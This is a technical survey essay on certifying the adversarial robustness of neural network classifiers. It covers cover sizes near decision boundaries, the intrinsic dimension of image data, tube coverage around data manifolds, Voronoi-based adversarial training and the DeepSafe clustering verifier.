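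In this example the boundary is parallel to the sides of the boxes, so large boxes can lie flush against it. Usually, balls nearer the boundary must also be smaller. Suppose the cover may leave out all inputs within a distance γ of the boundary. The remaining inputs form layers at distances γ to 2γ, 2γ to 4γ, and so on. A layer that starts at distance s has a volume of roughly s times the area of the boundary, and a tile of width comparable to s has a volume of roughly s^d, so the layer needs about s^−(d−1) tiles. Each layer needs about 2^(d−1) times as many tiles as the next one out, so the innermost layer dominates the total, which is of order γ^−(d−1).

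Mathematicians call such an arrangement a Whitney decomposition. *On bounds for the remainder term of counting functions* (Kombrink and Schmidt, 2023) describes a version that uses cubes, each at a distance from the boundary of between one and four times its diagonal. The paper shows that the number of cubes with side 2^−k is at most a constant times 2^(kD), where D is the Minkowski dimension of the boundary. This exponent describes how fast the boundary's covering number grows as the balls shrink. For a smooth surface, or one made of finitely many flat pieces like the decision boundary of a typical ReLU network, D is d − 1. Rougher boundaries have a larger D and need more cubes.

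Käenmäki, Lehrbäck and Vuorinen (2012) prove a matching lower bound in *Dimensions, Whitney covers, and tubular neighborhoods*. Their covers use balls with a radius of one eighth of the distance from their centre to the boundary. They prove that the number of balls grows at exactly the rate D if the boundary is porous, meaning that it has a hole of comparable size near each of its points at every scale. Flat pieces satisfy this condition.

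If all tiles had a width of about γ, the cover would need on the order of γ^−d tiles. Adapting their size to the distance from the boundary reduces this number by a factor of about 1/γ. For digits and γ = 0.01, the cover then needs about 10^1566 tiles instead of 10^1568, ignoring factors that do not depend on γ.

Whitney tiles are smaller than they need to be, because a certified ball may extend up to the boundary. How much larger balls reduce the number needed depends on the norm and the boundary. If an l2 ball of radius R touches a flat boundary, its cross-section at distance γ from the boundary has radius about √(2Rγ). For small γ this is much wider than γ, and the number of balls needed falls to order γ^(−(d−1)/2), or about 10^783 for digits. But an l∞ ball touches a diagonal boundary, such as the one between bright and dark images, only at a corner. Its cross-section at distance γ has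 a width proportional to γ no matter how large the ball is, so γ^(−(d−1)) is the best possible order. In both cases the exponent grows in proportion to d.

### Whether certification is futile

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are "necessarily futile". They object in particular to testing a network at inputs sampled from a data set, which is the usual practice, including in the verification competition. Either the sample misses the non-robust inputs that must exist, and the network is wrongly judged robust, or it includes one, and the network inevitably fails.

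This is a sound objection to a claim about every input, and such claims do occur. Proposition 4 is aimed at a definition from the 2019 paper on randomized smoothing, which calls a classifier certifiably robust if one can easily guarantee, for any input, a constant prediction "within some set around" it. If the set has to be a ball of positive radius, no classifier that assigns two labels on the cube meets the definition. But the definition does not fix the radius, and every input off the boundary has some ball with a single label. The condition therefore fails only on the boundary, which usually has no volume. It would fail throughout a band around the boundary only if the radius were fixed.

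The objection does not invalidate an individual certificate. In the one-input example, a certificate of radius 0.6 at the point 0 is true because the threshold at 0.6946 lies outside that radius. The objection also does not make a certified accuracy figure false, since that figure counts only test images.

Two months earlier, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) had set out what certificates do guarantee. One of its theorems concerns a distribution of natural inputs, each of which an adversary may move by up to ε. The theorem assumes that natural inputs of different classes are at least 2ε apart, and that the true label does not change within ε of any natural input. Under these assumptions, a network that is correct and certified at a natural input is also correct at every point the adversary can move that input to. The network's accuracy under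 any such attack is therefore at least its certified accuracy on the natural distribution, which a test set can estimate.

This theorem avoids the impossibility result by assuming that natural inputs of different classes form separate pieces with space between them. A decision boundary can then run through that space without coming within ε of any natural input.

A second theorem makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs. The classifier tries to certify each input as it arrives, and declines to answer if it can't. When it answers, it would give the same label to every input within ε of the one it received. If an adversary has moved the input by at most ε, the original would therefore get the same label, so the attack has not changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, and Mangal and colleagues note that an adversary can exploit the check by causing the classifier to decline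 more often.

Izza and Marques-Silva anticipate the appeal to a distribution. They reply that researchers infer the distribution from a negligible fraction of the input space, and that an unlikely input is still possible. Both points limit how far one can trust the first theorem, especially if attackers can choose the inputs, but they do not affect the second theorem, which holds for any input. Concluding that certification is futile therefore goes too far. The propositions rule out a certificate for the whole domain, but not certificates for stated inputs or a guarantee for a stated distribution.

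### Definitions that a classifier can satisfy

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of global robustness. Most usable definitions either exclude inputs near the decision boundary or limit how much the model's scores can change, instead of requiring the label to stay the same.

Distance to the boundary is hard to compute, so several definitions exempt inputs with low confidence instead. Confidence is the largest output of the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues compare two versions in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026). The asymmetric version, from earlier work by Athavale and others, requires every input within ε of x to have the same label as x if the confidence at x is above a threshold τ. The new, symmetric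 version requires two inputs within ε of each other to have the same label only if both have confidence above τ. It therefore allows a small change to turn a "dog" with confidence above τ into a "cat" only if the confidence in "cat" is τ or lower.

Their example has one real input x and two classes, with scores x and 0. The label changes at x = 0, and the confidence reaches 0.75 at x = ±ln 3, or about ±1.1. Confident inputs with different labels are therefore at least 2 ln 3, or about 2.2, apart. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the classifier satisfies the symmetric version. It violates the asymmetric version because the input 1.1 is confident, but the input −0.4 is only 1.5 away and has the other label. In general, the asymmetric version needs a low-confidence band about 2ε wide between two labels, while a width of ε is enough for the symmetric version.

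*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) adapts the confidence-based definition to discrete inputs. Each numerical feature may change by a whole number of steps, and categorical features must stay the same.

These definitions do not limit how much of the domain is exempt. A network with low confidence everywhere satisfies both versions trivially, and in the brightness example, exempting all inputs within 0.1 of the boundary would remove nearly the whole cube. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measures the exempt part by probability instead of volume. It defines boundary risk as the probability that an input is classified correctly but lies within the perturbation radius of the decision boundary. The inputs come from a generative program fitted to examples of each class, which is meant to produce meaningful images well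 away from the true class boundaries. Boundary risk can be zero under such a distribution, but the method only estimates it statistically, and the estimate's relevance to real inputs depends on how well the program represents them.

The score-based definition of Katz and colleagues requires every label's score to differ by less than some amount η between any two inputs within ε of each other. It applies to all inputs and can hold even at a decision boundary, because two labels can swap places there while their scores barely change. If every score has Lipschitz constant K, the definition holds for every η above Kε. *gRoMA* (2023) uses a probabilistic version of the condition, for one label at a time, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) still uses a two-parameter condition of this kind.

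Suppose a guarantee ensures that every score changes by less than η within distance ε of x. If the top score at x leads every other score by at least 2η, the lead shrinks by less than 2η within that distance, so the label cannot change. The guarantee therefore implies label robustness for all inputs with a large enough lead, which is much the same as a confidence-based definition. Izza and Marques-Silva consider conditions on output values uninteresting for classification because a small difference in scores can still change the label, but this applies only near the boundary, where the lead is less than 2η.

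Certificates that bound changes in a network's scores can also cover the input space completely. Katz and colleagues define a local version of this bound, which limits how much the scores change around one input. They tested it at five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, with perturbations of up to 0.018. Three inputs satisfied a bound of 0.01 on the change, four satisfied 0.02 and all five satisfied 0.03. The slowest proof took more than ten hours on one machine.

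An argument like the adding-up lemma extends such results to a whole domain. If every score stays less than η/2 from its value at each center of a δ-cover, throughout the ball of radius δ + ε around that center, then each score differs by less than η between any two inputs within ε of each other. This cover has no gap at the decision boundary, but it needs as many balls as any other cover with spacing δ.

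## How little balls around data cover near the data

One objection to these counts is that a cover only has to contain realistic inputs, because no classifier needs to be robust on random static. According to the manifold hypothesis, realistic inputs lie on or near a curved surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Its intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions in which an input can change while staying on the surface. For pictures of one digit, these directions might include the slant, size and stroke thickness. The number of balls of small radius r needed to cover a k-dimensional set grows like (1/r)^k, so the exponent would be k instead of the input dimension d.

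### How many dimensions real images have

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated k from the distances between neighbouring images. On a k-dimensional surface, the number of data points within a distance t of an image grows like t^k, so if k is large, an image's tenth-nearest neighbour is only slightly farther away than its nearest. Let T_j be the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour. Pope and colleagues averaged log(T_m/T_j) over all j below a chosen m and over all images, and estimated k as the reciprocal of that average.

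With m between 3 and 20, the dimension estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values each. The method was also tested on pictures of dogs made by an image generator with only ten free inputs. The true dimension of these pictures was at most ten, and the estimates settled near ten.

Later work suggests that such estimates are too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) tested two common estimators based on neighbour distances on 5,000 points drawn from balls of known dimension. Both underestimated the dimension, and the error grew with the true dimension. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, propose an estimator that recovered the dimension of spheres with 10 to 40 dimensions, while older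 methods gave lower values. It also gives higher values for real images, although for single MNIST digits all the methods they compared give estimates between 13 and 31. To check the estimates, they trained networks to compress each digit into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error was about a fifth higher when they set the number of values to an older method's estimate of k than when they used the new estimate, and using more values than the new estimate did not reduce the error further.

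A different approach gives much larger values. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the manifold, the corrections that remove noise point straight back to it, so they span d − k independent directions. With this approach, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) obtained values from 66 to 120 for the ten MNIST digits. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9.

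So estimates for the same small images differ by a factor of ten or more. Pope and colleagues also caution that nobody can be sure a data set lies near a manifold.

These numbers give a rough estimate of the cover's size if we treat the manifold as a flat unit cube of dimension k. The formula for boxes then gives a cover of ⌈1/(2r)⌉^k boxes of side 2r.

| Images | Basis of the estimate | k | l∞ radius | Boxes needed |
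|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | neighbour distances | 7 to 13 | 0.1 | 78,125 to 1.2 billion |
| MNIST, single digits | diffusion model | 66 to 120 | 0.1 | about 10^46 to 10^84 |
| CIFAR-10 | neighbour distances | 13 to 26 | 8/255 | about 5 × 10^15 to 2 × 10^31 |
| ImageNet | neighbour distances | 26 to 43 | 8/255 | about 2 × 10^31 to 6 × 10^51 |

A curved manifold can have far more k-dimensional volume than a unit cube, and would then need more boxes. The objection is still partly right, because all these numbers are far below the 10^548 boxes needed for the whole cube of digit images, and at the lowest estimates for MNIST a cover would be practical. For colour photographs, a cover is infeasible even at the lowest estimate.

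Without a formal description of natural images, nobody can prove that a list of images covers the data manifold. Covering only the manifold is also not enough, because an adversary can move an input off it.

### The tube around the data manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies an adversary who picks any point on the data manifold and moves it by up to ε. In its model, each class has its own manifold, and the data manifold is the union of these. To resist the adversary, a classifier must be correct throughout the tube, the set of all points within ε of the data manifold. The tube has all d dimensions of the input space, even if the manifold is a curve or a sheet. A k-dimensional manifold has codimension d − k, the number of independent directions perpendicular to it. For a two-dimensional sheet of 784-pixel digit images, the codimension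 is 782.

Their Theorem 5 bounds the share of the tube's volume that balls around n sample points can cover in the l2 norm, when the balls have the same radius ε as the tube. Together, the n balls cover a volume of at most n · V_d · ε^d, where V_d is the volume of a d-dimensional l2 ball of radius 1.

For the volume of the tube, imagine a (d − k)-dimensional ball of radius ε at each point of the manifold, perpendicular to it. If ε is small enough, these perpendicular balls do not meet. Let A be the manifold's k-dimensional volume, meaning its length if it is a curve and its area if it is a sheet. The volume of the tube is then at least V_(d−k) · ε^(d−k) · A. This holds for flat sheets, while the tubes of some curved manifolds are smaller, so for those the bound is only approximate. Dividing the two volumes gives

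covered share ≤ n · (ε^k / A) · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1).

When the codimension is large, the right-hand side is about n · (ε^k / A) · (2π/(d − k))^(k/2). For a fixed number of samples, it tends to zero as the codimension grows.

One might hope to fix this with enough samples to cover the manifold itself. Take a flat k-dimensional sheet with sides of length L, and place samples on a grid with spacing 2ε/√k. Every point of the sheet is then within ε of a sample, and the grid has about (√k · L/(2ε))^k points. With this n, and with A = L^k, both L and ε cancel:

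covered share ≤ π^(k/2) · (√k/2)^k · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1).

For digit images, d is 784. The balls contain every point of the sheet, but they cover at most π/392 · 1/2, or about 0.4%, of its tube if k is 2, and about 3 parts in 10^9 if k is 10.

This is because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. Half the volume of a 782-dimensional ball lies in the outermost 0.09% of its radius, so a typical point of the tube is almost the full distance ε from the sheet. A ball of radius ε around a sample contains points that far from the sheet only if they are within about 0.04ε of the sample, measured along the sheet.

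Theorem 6 turns the calculation around and asks how many balls of radius ε the whole tube of a flat sheet needs. Comparing the same two volumes shows that the number is at least

(L/ε)^k · π^(−k/2) · Γ(d/2 + 1) / Γ((d − k)/2 + 1),

which grows like (d − k)^(k/2). For fixed k this is a power of the codimension, so it grows much more slowly than the exponential count for the whole cube. It can still be large. Take a square sheet with sides of 20 in the space of digit images, and let ε be 1. A grid of 225 balls covers the sheet, but covering its tube takes about 50,000.

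### Certificates wider than the tube

Both theorems assume that the certified radius equals the radius of the tube. With wider certificates, the result is very different. Suppose every point on a flat sheet is within δ of a sample. By Pythagoras, any point within ε of the sheet is then at most √(ε² + δ²) from a sample. Balls of this radius around the samples therefore cover the tube, no matter how many directions are perpendicular to the sheet.

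For example, suppose the tube around the same square sheet has radius 0.5. Covering it in 784 dimensions takes at least about 200,000 balls with certificates of radius 0.5. With certificates of radius 1, 324 balls are enough in any input dimension, centered on an 18 by 18 grid of samples that includes the edges of the sheet. On a curved manifold, the adding-up lemma gives a similar result for certificates of radius δ + ε.

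The codimension is an obstacle mainly when the certified radius is barely larger than the radius of robustness one wants to prove. If the network's decision boundary is far enough from the data to allow much larger certified balls, the number of balls depends only on k, though it still grows exponentially with k.

Coverage of the tube also depends on the norm. Many image certificates use the l∞ norm, whose balls are boxes, so the manifold's orientation matters. If only k pixels vary, the sheet is parallel to the sides of the boxes, and boxes that cover the sheet also cover its whole tube if there are samples along its edges. At the other extreme, images that differ only in overall brightness form a diagonal line. Boxes placed corner to corner along it cover the whole line but only 1/d of its tube, or 0.13% for digit images.

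The classifier's correctness is unproved at points of the tube outside every ball, but it may still be correct there, so these volumes don't measure its mistakes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell expect adversarial examples to remain if the classifier behaves arbitrarily outside the balls, but they also give an example of a classifier that behaves well there.

### Nearest neighbours need fewer samples

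The example is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. Let R be the shortest distance from the data manifold to any point that is equally close to two classes and no closer to any other. Any two class manifolds are then at least 2R apart.

If an input q lies within ε of its own class's manifold, its distance from every other class is at least 2R − ε. If the training points form a δ-cover of the data manifold, some training point from q's class lies within δ + ε of q. The classifier is therefore correct at q if δ + ε < 2R − ε, or equivalently δ < 2(R − ε).

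Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with a ball-based learner, which guarantees the correct label within R of each training point and may do anything elsewhere. The balls contain the whole tube if δ is at most R − ε, which is half the limit for nearest neighbours.

These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. Theorem 4 gives exact thresholds for one case. Each of two classes occupies a flat k-dimensional sheet, and the sheets are parallel and 2 apart, so R is 1. By Pythagoras again, the farthest points of the tube are √(ε² + δ²) from the nearest sample of their own class. For nearest neighbours, this distance must be at most 2 − ε, so δ can be as large as 2√(1 − ε). For the ball-based learner, it must be at most 1, so δ can be no larger than √(1 − ε²). The ratio of these spacings is 2/√(1 + ε), which is at least √2 for any ε up to 1. Since the number of samples grows like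 δ^(−k), the ball-based learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many. This factor is 32 for k = 10 and about 1,000 for k = 20. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), states the result more cautiously, leaving a constant factor open.

The advantage comes from the shape of the regions. A training point's Voronoi cell contains every input closer to that point than to any other training point, so the cells fill the whole space. When the samples are dense, the cells are also long in the directions that lead off the manifold, where balls of the tube's own radius leave parts of the tube uncovered.

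The theorem applies to a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. A neural network's predicted label can change inside a Voronoi cell, so the theorem does not provide a complete set of certificates for a network. A verifier would have to check each cell separately.

### Experiments with circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of codimension on two artificial problems to which they could add dimensions. In CIRCLES, the classes are concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, each with 1,000 random training points and 1,000 test points. In PLANES, the classes are two parallel squares with sides of 20, placed 2 apart. The 450 training points form grids on the squares, and the test points are the centres of the grid cells. R is 1 in both problems. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell averaged results over 20 trained networks and used two standard attacks, one that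 follows the gradient of the network's error in a single large step and one that follows it in many small steps.

On CIRCLES, networks with ordinary training became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled almost all of the same adversarial examples correctly.

On PLANES, they used adversarial training, which repeatedly searches a ball around each training point for inputs that the network gets wrong and trains the network on them. Although the balls had radius 1, attacks with perturbations smaller than 1 still succeeded, and smaller perturbations were enough in higher codimension. The nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors. Increasing the training set to 1,682 and then 6,498 points made the networks more robust, particularly in low codimension, but they remained less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

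The theorems explain only part of this result. In the 450-point version, each test point is exactly 1 away from the nearest training points, so any step off the plane leaves every ball. With 1,682 points, every point of the squares is within 0.5 of a training point, and the balls of radius 1 contain every point up to 0.87 above the squares, whatever the codimension. A network that was correct in all these balls would resist perturbations of that size. Yet Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report in their follow-up that denser samples brought no notable improvement in high codimension. This suggests that the networks also made mistakes inside the balls, which is possible because adversarial training searches for errors but doesn't prove that none remain.

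On CIRCLES in codimension 1, 88% of successful perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. In codimension 500, the figure was 93%, but this is weak evidence because more than 99.9% of random directions in 501 dimensions are that close to perpendicular.

On MNIST, adversarial examples made to fool an adversarially trained network, with an l∞ size of 0.5, reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept an accuracy of 78% on them. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled that classifier, but the network resisted it.

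### Training on Voronoi cells

The 2019 paper replaces the balls in adversarial training with Voronoi cells. For each training point, the search for errors moves in small steps along the gradient and stops before it leaves the cell. To save time, the method checks distances to only the ten nearest training points from each of the other classes. It needs no preset radius, because a cell is smaller where another class is close.

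Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the methods by averaging a network's accuracy under attack over all perturbation sizes up to a maximum. On PLANES, training with Voronoi cells instead of balls raised this average from 0.94 to 0.99 in codimension 10, and from 0.87 to 0.92 in codimension 500. On MNIST, it rose from 0.67 to 0.81. The two methods performed almost equally on MNIST up to an l∞ perturbation size of 0.3, the radius of the balls used in training. At 0.4, the Voronoi-trained network was still 76.3% accurate, while the ball-trained network was only 2.6% accurate. Part of the gap comes from the choice of radius, since retraining with balls of radius 0.4 raised the older method's average to 0.76. On CIFAR-10, both methods averaged 0.29, and the Voronoi-trained network was less accurate on unaltered images.

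Changing the shape of the training region therefore helped most on simple data. All these figures come from attacks, so they are upper bounds on true robustness rather than certificates.

### Blind spots in real data

In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) looked for weak points between the training examples of real data sets. They attacked adversarially trained networks and measured how far each test image was from its five nearest training images. They measured distance between the features that a network computes from the images, because pixel distances are a poor guide to similarity.

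Attacks succeeded more often on test images farther from the training data. Among correctly classified test images, the success rate was 6.4% for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10. Ranking the data sets by the statistical mismatch between their training and test images gives the same order.

Zhang and colleagues then created what they call blind-spot images, which people and the network still recognise but on which the network loses its usual robustness. They multiplied all pixel values, on a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, by a factor slightly below 1, and sometimes added a constant. With a factor of 0.7, the network still classified 98.4% of MNIST test digits correctly, but attacks with an l∞ size of up to 0.3 succeeded on 98.6% of them, up from 9.7% on the original images. Lower contrast makes digits of different classes more alike, which could account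 for part of the increase. But when Zhang and colleagues reduced the maximum attack size by the same factor, to 0.21, attacks still succeeded on 82.45%.

The experiment shows how narrow the robust region around ordinary digits can be. It is less clear that distance from the training data is the cause, because the altered digits were hardly farther from the training images than the originals were, according to the feature-based measure. The measure therefore could not reliably detect them.

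Zhang and colleagues found similar blind spots in networks trained to have certificates at their training images. The certificates remain valid, but high certified accuracy on the original test digits does not carry over to digits with slightly different contrast.

### How much codimension explains

It is hard to use photographs to test whether adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, because nobody knows exactly where the manifold is. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this problem by training a network to decide whether a curve crosses itself in artificial 60-by-60-pixel images. A program drew the images, so the experimenters knew which images belonged to the manifold and could compute the correct label for each.

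After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75% accurate. Attacks of l2 size 0.15 that could change any pixel reduced this to 12.86%. When the attacks could use only images that the program might have drawn, the most effective one reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. The network was therefore vulnerable mainly to images off the manifold.

Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to the training images, with a typical l2 size of 4.8, 32 times that of the attack. Accuracy under unrestricted attack rose to 92.84%. A network can thus learn to be correct in most of the tube even though small balls around its training images, however many there are, cover almost none of the tube's volume. At 120 by 120 pixels, with the attack size doubled to keep the change per pixel the same, accuracy was lower, at 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because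 the volume around the manifold grows so quickly.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that a larger codimension d − k makes a normally trained two-layer ReLU network more vulnerable to perturbations off the manifold, while its accuracy on ordinary data stays the same.

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) argue that codimension cannot be the full explanation, because earlier experiments also found adversarial examples on the manifold. They study the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample this set, they start from random static and change it until the network assigns it to the class with at least 90% confidence. They then measure how many directions the resulting images vary in.

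For CIFAR-10, natural images of one class vary in about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. The inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to one class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. This figure is partly due to the random starting points, because a small change to the input is enough to make a fragile network confident. Still, it shows that images that look like static but are confidently classified as a cat exist almost everywhere in the cube. For the most robust networks, the figure is about 250.

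Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust. All 18 classify the same images, with the same codimension, yet their accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to over 70%. High codimension leaves a lot of room for adversarial examples near the data, but training greatly affects how much of that room they occupy.

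## Clustering data into regions and certifying each one: DeepSafe

Balls around individual data points cover little of the space near the data unless they are wide. One way to get wider regions is to cluster the data. If hundreds of neighbouring points share a label, the network may give that label to the whole region they occupy, and one proof could then replace hundreds. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) automates this idea and tests it on two networks, one with 5 inputs and one with 784.

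### Choosing the regions

DeepSafe starts from inputs with known labels and groups them with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means picks k centres at random, assigns every point to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until no point changes group.

Ordinary k-means ignores labels, so Gopinath and colleagues repeat it until every cluster has a single label. They first set k to the number of different labels in the data. If a resulting cluster contains several labels, they run k-means again on that cluster alone, with k set to the number of labels in it. In their two-dimensional illustration, the first run produces two clusters that both mix stars and circles, and further runs split these into three clusters of stars and two of circles.

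Each finished cluster has a centroid, the mean of its points. The smallest ball around the centroid that contains the whole cluster has radius R, the largest distance from the centroid to any of the points. Near the edge of that ball, data may be sparse and the right label uncertain. DeepSafe therefore uses a smaller ball around the centroid as the candidate tile, with radius r equal to the average distance from the centroid to the points.

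DeepSafe then ranks the clusters by density, defined as the number of points divided by r, and ignores sparse ones. This density is per unit of distance rather than volume. In five dimensions, a cluster with ten times the points and five times the radius of another has twice the density by this definition, although its ball has 3,125 times the volume.

### One query for each wrong label

The proofs come from Reluplex, the 2017 verifier of Katz and colleagues. For a cluster with centroid c, radius r and label l, DeepSafe takes each other label j in turn and asks whether any input x satisfies

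‖x − c‖₁ ≤ r and score_j(x) ≥ score_l(x).

(ACAS Xu networks choose the label with the lowest score, so the second inequality is reversed for them.) If no such x exists, the network never chooses label j in the region, so it has targeted robustness against j there. If this holds for every wrong label, the region has a full local certificate. A network with five labels needs four queries per cluster, and a digit classifier needs nine.

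Gopinath and colleagues introduced targeted robustness because a network may be unable to satisfy a full certificate, and a user may not need one. In their example, a car must never confuse red and green traffic lights, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. A region around images of green lights can then be useful even if the network classifies some images in it as yellow.

The query is stricter than this purpose requires. Suppose that a region's label is green, and that at some input in the region the scores are 4 for yellow, 3 for red and 2 for green. The network answers yellow, which is tolerable, but the input is still a counterexample in the query for red because red scores higher than green. As Gopinath and colleagues point out, a counterexample for j need not be an input that the network labels j. It shows that l does not score strictly highest throughout the region, but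 the network may still never answer j there.

Reluplex usually finds a counterexample faster than it proves that none exists. DeepSafe therefore starts with the wrong label with the highest score at the centroid, which is the most likely to score higher than l nearby. The current competition format, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, puts all the wrong labels into one query, which checks whether the network predicts any of them in the region. A single query is simpler, but if it returns a counterexample for one label, it doesn't show whether the network can predict the others in the region.

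Small regions also make each query easier. A verifier generally has to consider two cases for each ReLU neuron, one for positive and one for negative input. If the neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout the region, only one case remains and the neuron is linear. DeepSafe gives Reluplex lower and upper bounds on every input in the cluster, which lets Reluplex detect such neurons before splitting cases. The queries are independent and can run in parallel.

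### The assumption about true labels

Gopinath and colleagues explicitly base DeepSafe on the hypothesis that every input within distance r of a cluster's centroid has the same true label as the cluster. If this holds, the network is wrong whenever it gives an input in that region a different label.

The hypothesis can fail even at a labelled data point. Suppose four points with label A lie at (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 0), and one point with label B lies at (0, 1.5). K-means can stop with the four A points in one cluster and the B point in another. The A cluster's centroid is (0, 0) and its average radius is 2, so its region contains the B point. A network that labels all five points correctly will therefore produce a "counterexample" in this region. Gopinath and colleagues recognise that regions of differently labelled clusters may overlap and suggest that using the average radius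 can help to separate them, but here the average radius is still too large.

Unrepresentative data can cause the opposite error. If the true label changes in a part of the region where nobody has collected data, the network may still give the cluster's label everywhere. DeepSafe then reports the region as safe even though the network mislabels part of it. Irrelevant inputs can also cause problems by making two points look close or distant for reasons unrelated to their labels.

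Like any local certificate, a successful DeepSafe proof concerns only the network's answers, not the true labels. The hypothesis therefore remains an assumption, as it was for Huang and colleagues with regions around single images, although Gopinath and colleagues write that a successful proof establishes it. DeepSafe's contribution is to choose the size of the region from the data rather than by hand.

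### Results on two networks

The experiments used one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks and a classifier for MNIST digits. Each cluster had a time limit of 12 hours.

| | ACAS Xu | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Input dimension | 5 | 784 |
| Labelled points | 2,662,704 | 60,000 |
| Distance used for clustering | l2 | l1 |
| Clusters with two or more points | 7,100 | 4,524 |
| Clusters with a single point | 146 | 3,029 |
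| Clusters tried, densest first | 40 | 10 |
| Safe for every wrong label | 18 | 0 |
| Safe for some labels, time-out on the rest | 9 | 0 |
| Time-out on every label | 3 | 0 |
| Counterexample found | 6 | 10 |

The ACAS Xu outcomes account for 36 of the 40 clusters, and Gopinath and colleagues do not explain the other four. Domain experts confirmed that the 18 safe regions were plausible, meaning that one advisory is right throughout each region.

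The six clusters with counterexamples needed further checking, because a ball in the input space can contain flight situations that the network's developers do not consider valid tests. The five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two speeds. The developers advised that a valid counterexample should have the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues therefore searched two slices of each cluster in which only the distance and direction vary. One slice fixed the heading and speeds at the centroid's values, and the other fixed them at the combination that occurs most often in the cluster.

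For two of the six clusters, neither slice contained a counterexample. These clusters are still not safe, because the original counterexamples remain, but the result suggests that those counterexamples may not matter in practice. The other four clusters had valid counterexamples, such as a strong left turn where the correct advisory was a strong right turn. The experts accepted these as real errors but considered them unimportant borderline cases.

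Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2018) published a later version of *DeepSafe* at a verification conference. Its abstract reports "many regions which were safe" across the two networks, while the 2017 abstract reports "multiple regions". The counts above come from the 2017 version, and the later abstract neither confirms nor replaces them.

### How much of a safe cluster the proof covers

For ACAS Xu, DeepSafe measured clusters in l2 distance but verified them in l1 distance, using the same radius r. Reluplex handles constraints made of linear pieces, which can express an l1 ball but not an l2 ball.

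DeepSafe concludes that searching within l1 distance r of the centroid keeps the search inside the l2 ball of radius r. This is correct, but the paper justifies it with the inequality ‖x − c‖₁ ≤ ‖x − c‖₂, which is backwards. For example, a step of 1 along each of two axes has l1 length 2 and l2 length 1.41. The correct inequality is ‖x − c‖₂ ≤ ‖x − c‖₁, so every point within l1 distance r of the centroid is also within l2 distance r. The paper also acknowledges that a proof of safety then holds only for the part of the cluster that Reluplex checked.

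The volume formulas show how small that part is. In five dimensions, the l1 ball has volume (2r)⁵/5! = 32r⁵/120, or about 0.267r⁵. The l2 ball has volume 8π²r⁵/15, or about 5.264r⁵. The ratio is

0.267 / 5.264 ≈ 0.051,

so the proof covers about 5% of the candidate ball. The l1 ball reaches the full distance r only along the five axes. Along a diagonal it reaches r/√5, or about 0.45r, which is also the radius of the largest l2 ball that the proof certifies.

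One could instead verify a larger l1 ball, of radius √5·r, which contains the whole l2 ball, so a proof would certify the entire candidate region. But its volume is 2.8 times that of the l2 ball, so it is more likely to cross a decision boundary, and a counterexample might lie outside the cluster. Any counterexample in the smaller ball must lie inside the cluster.

The candidate balls would also leave space between them. A single run of k-means divides the whole input space into Voronoi cells around its centroids, but DeepSafe certifies at most a ball around the centroid of each cell. That ball can miss the cell's corners and may extend past its sides into a neighbouring cell. Suppose each cell were a five-dimensional cube with data spread evenly through it. The data's average l2 distance from the centre would be about 1.26 times half the cube's side, and an l1 ball of that radius would have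 less than 3% of the cube's volume. Even if every cluster were safe, the proofs would leave at least 97% of the space uncovered, including most of the data.

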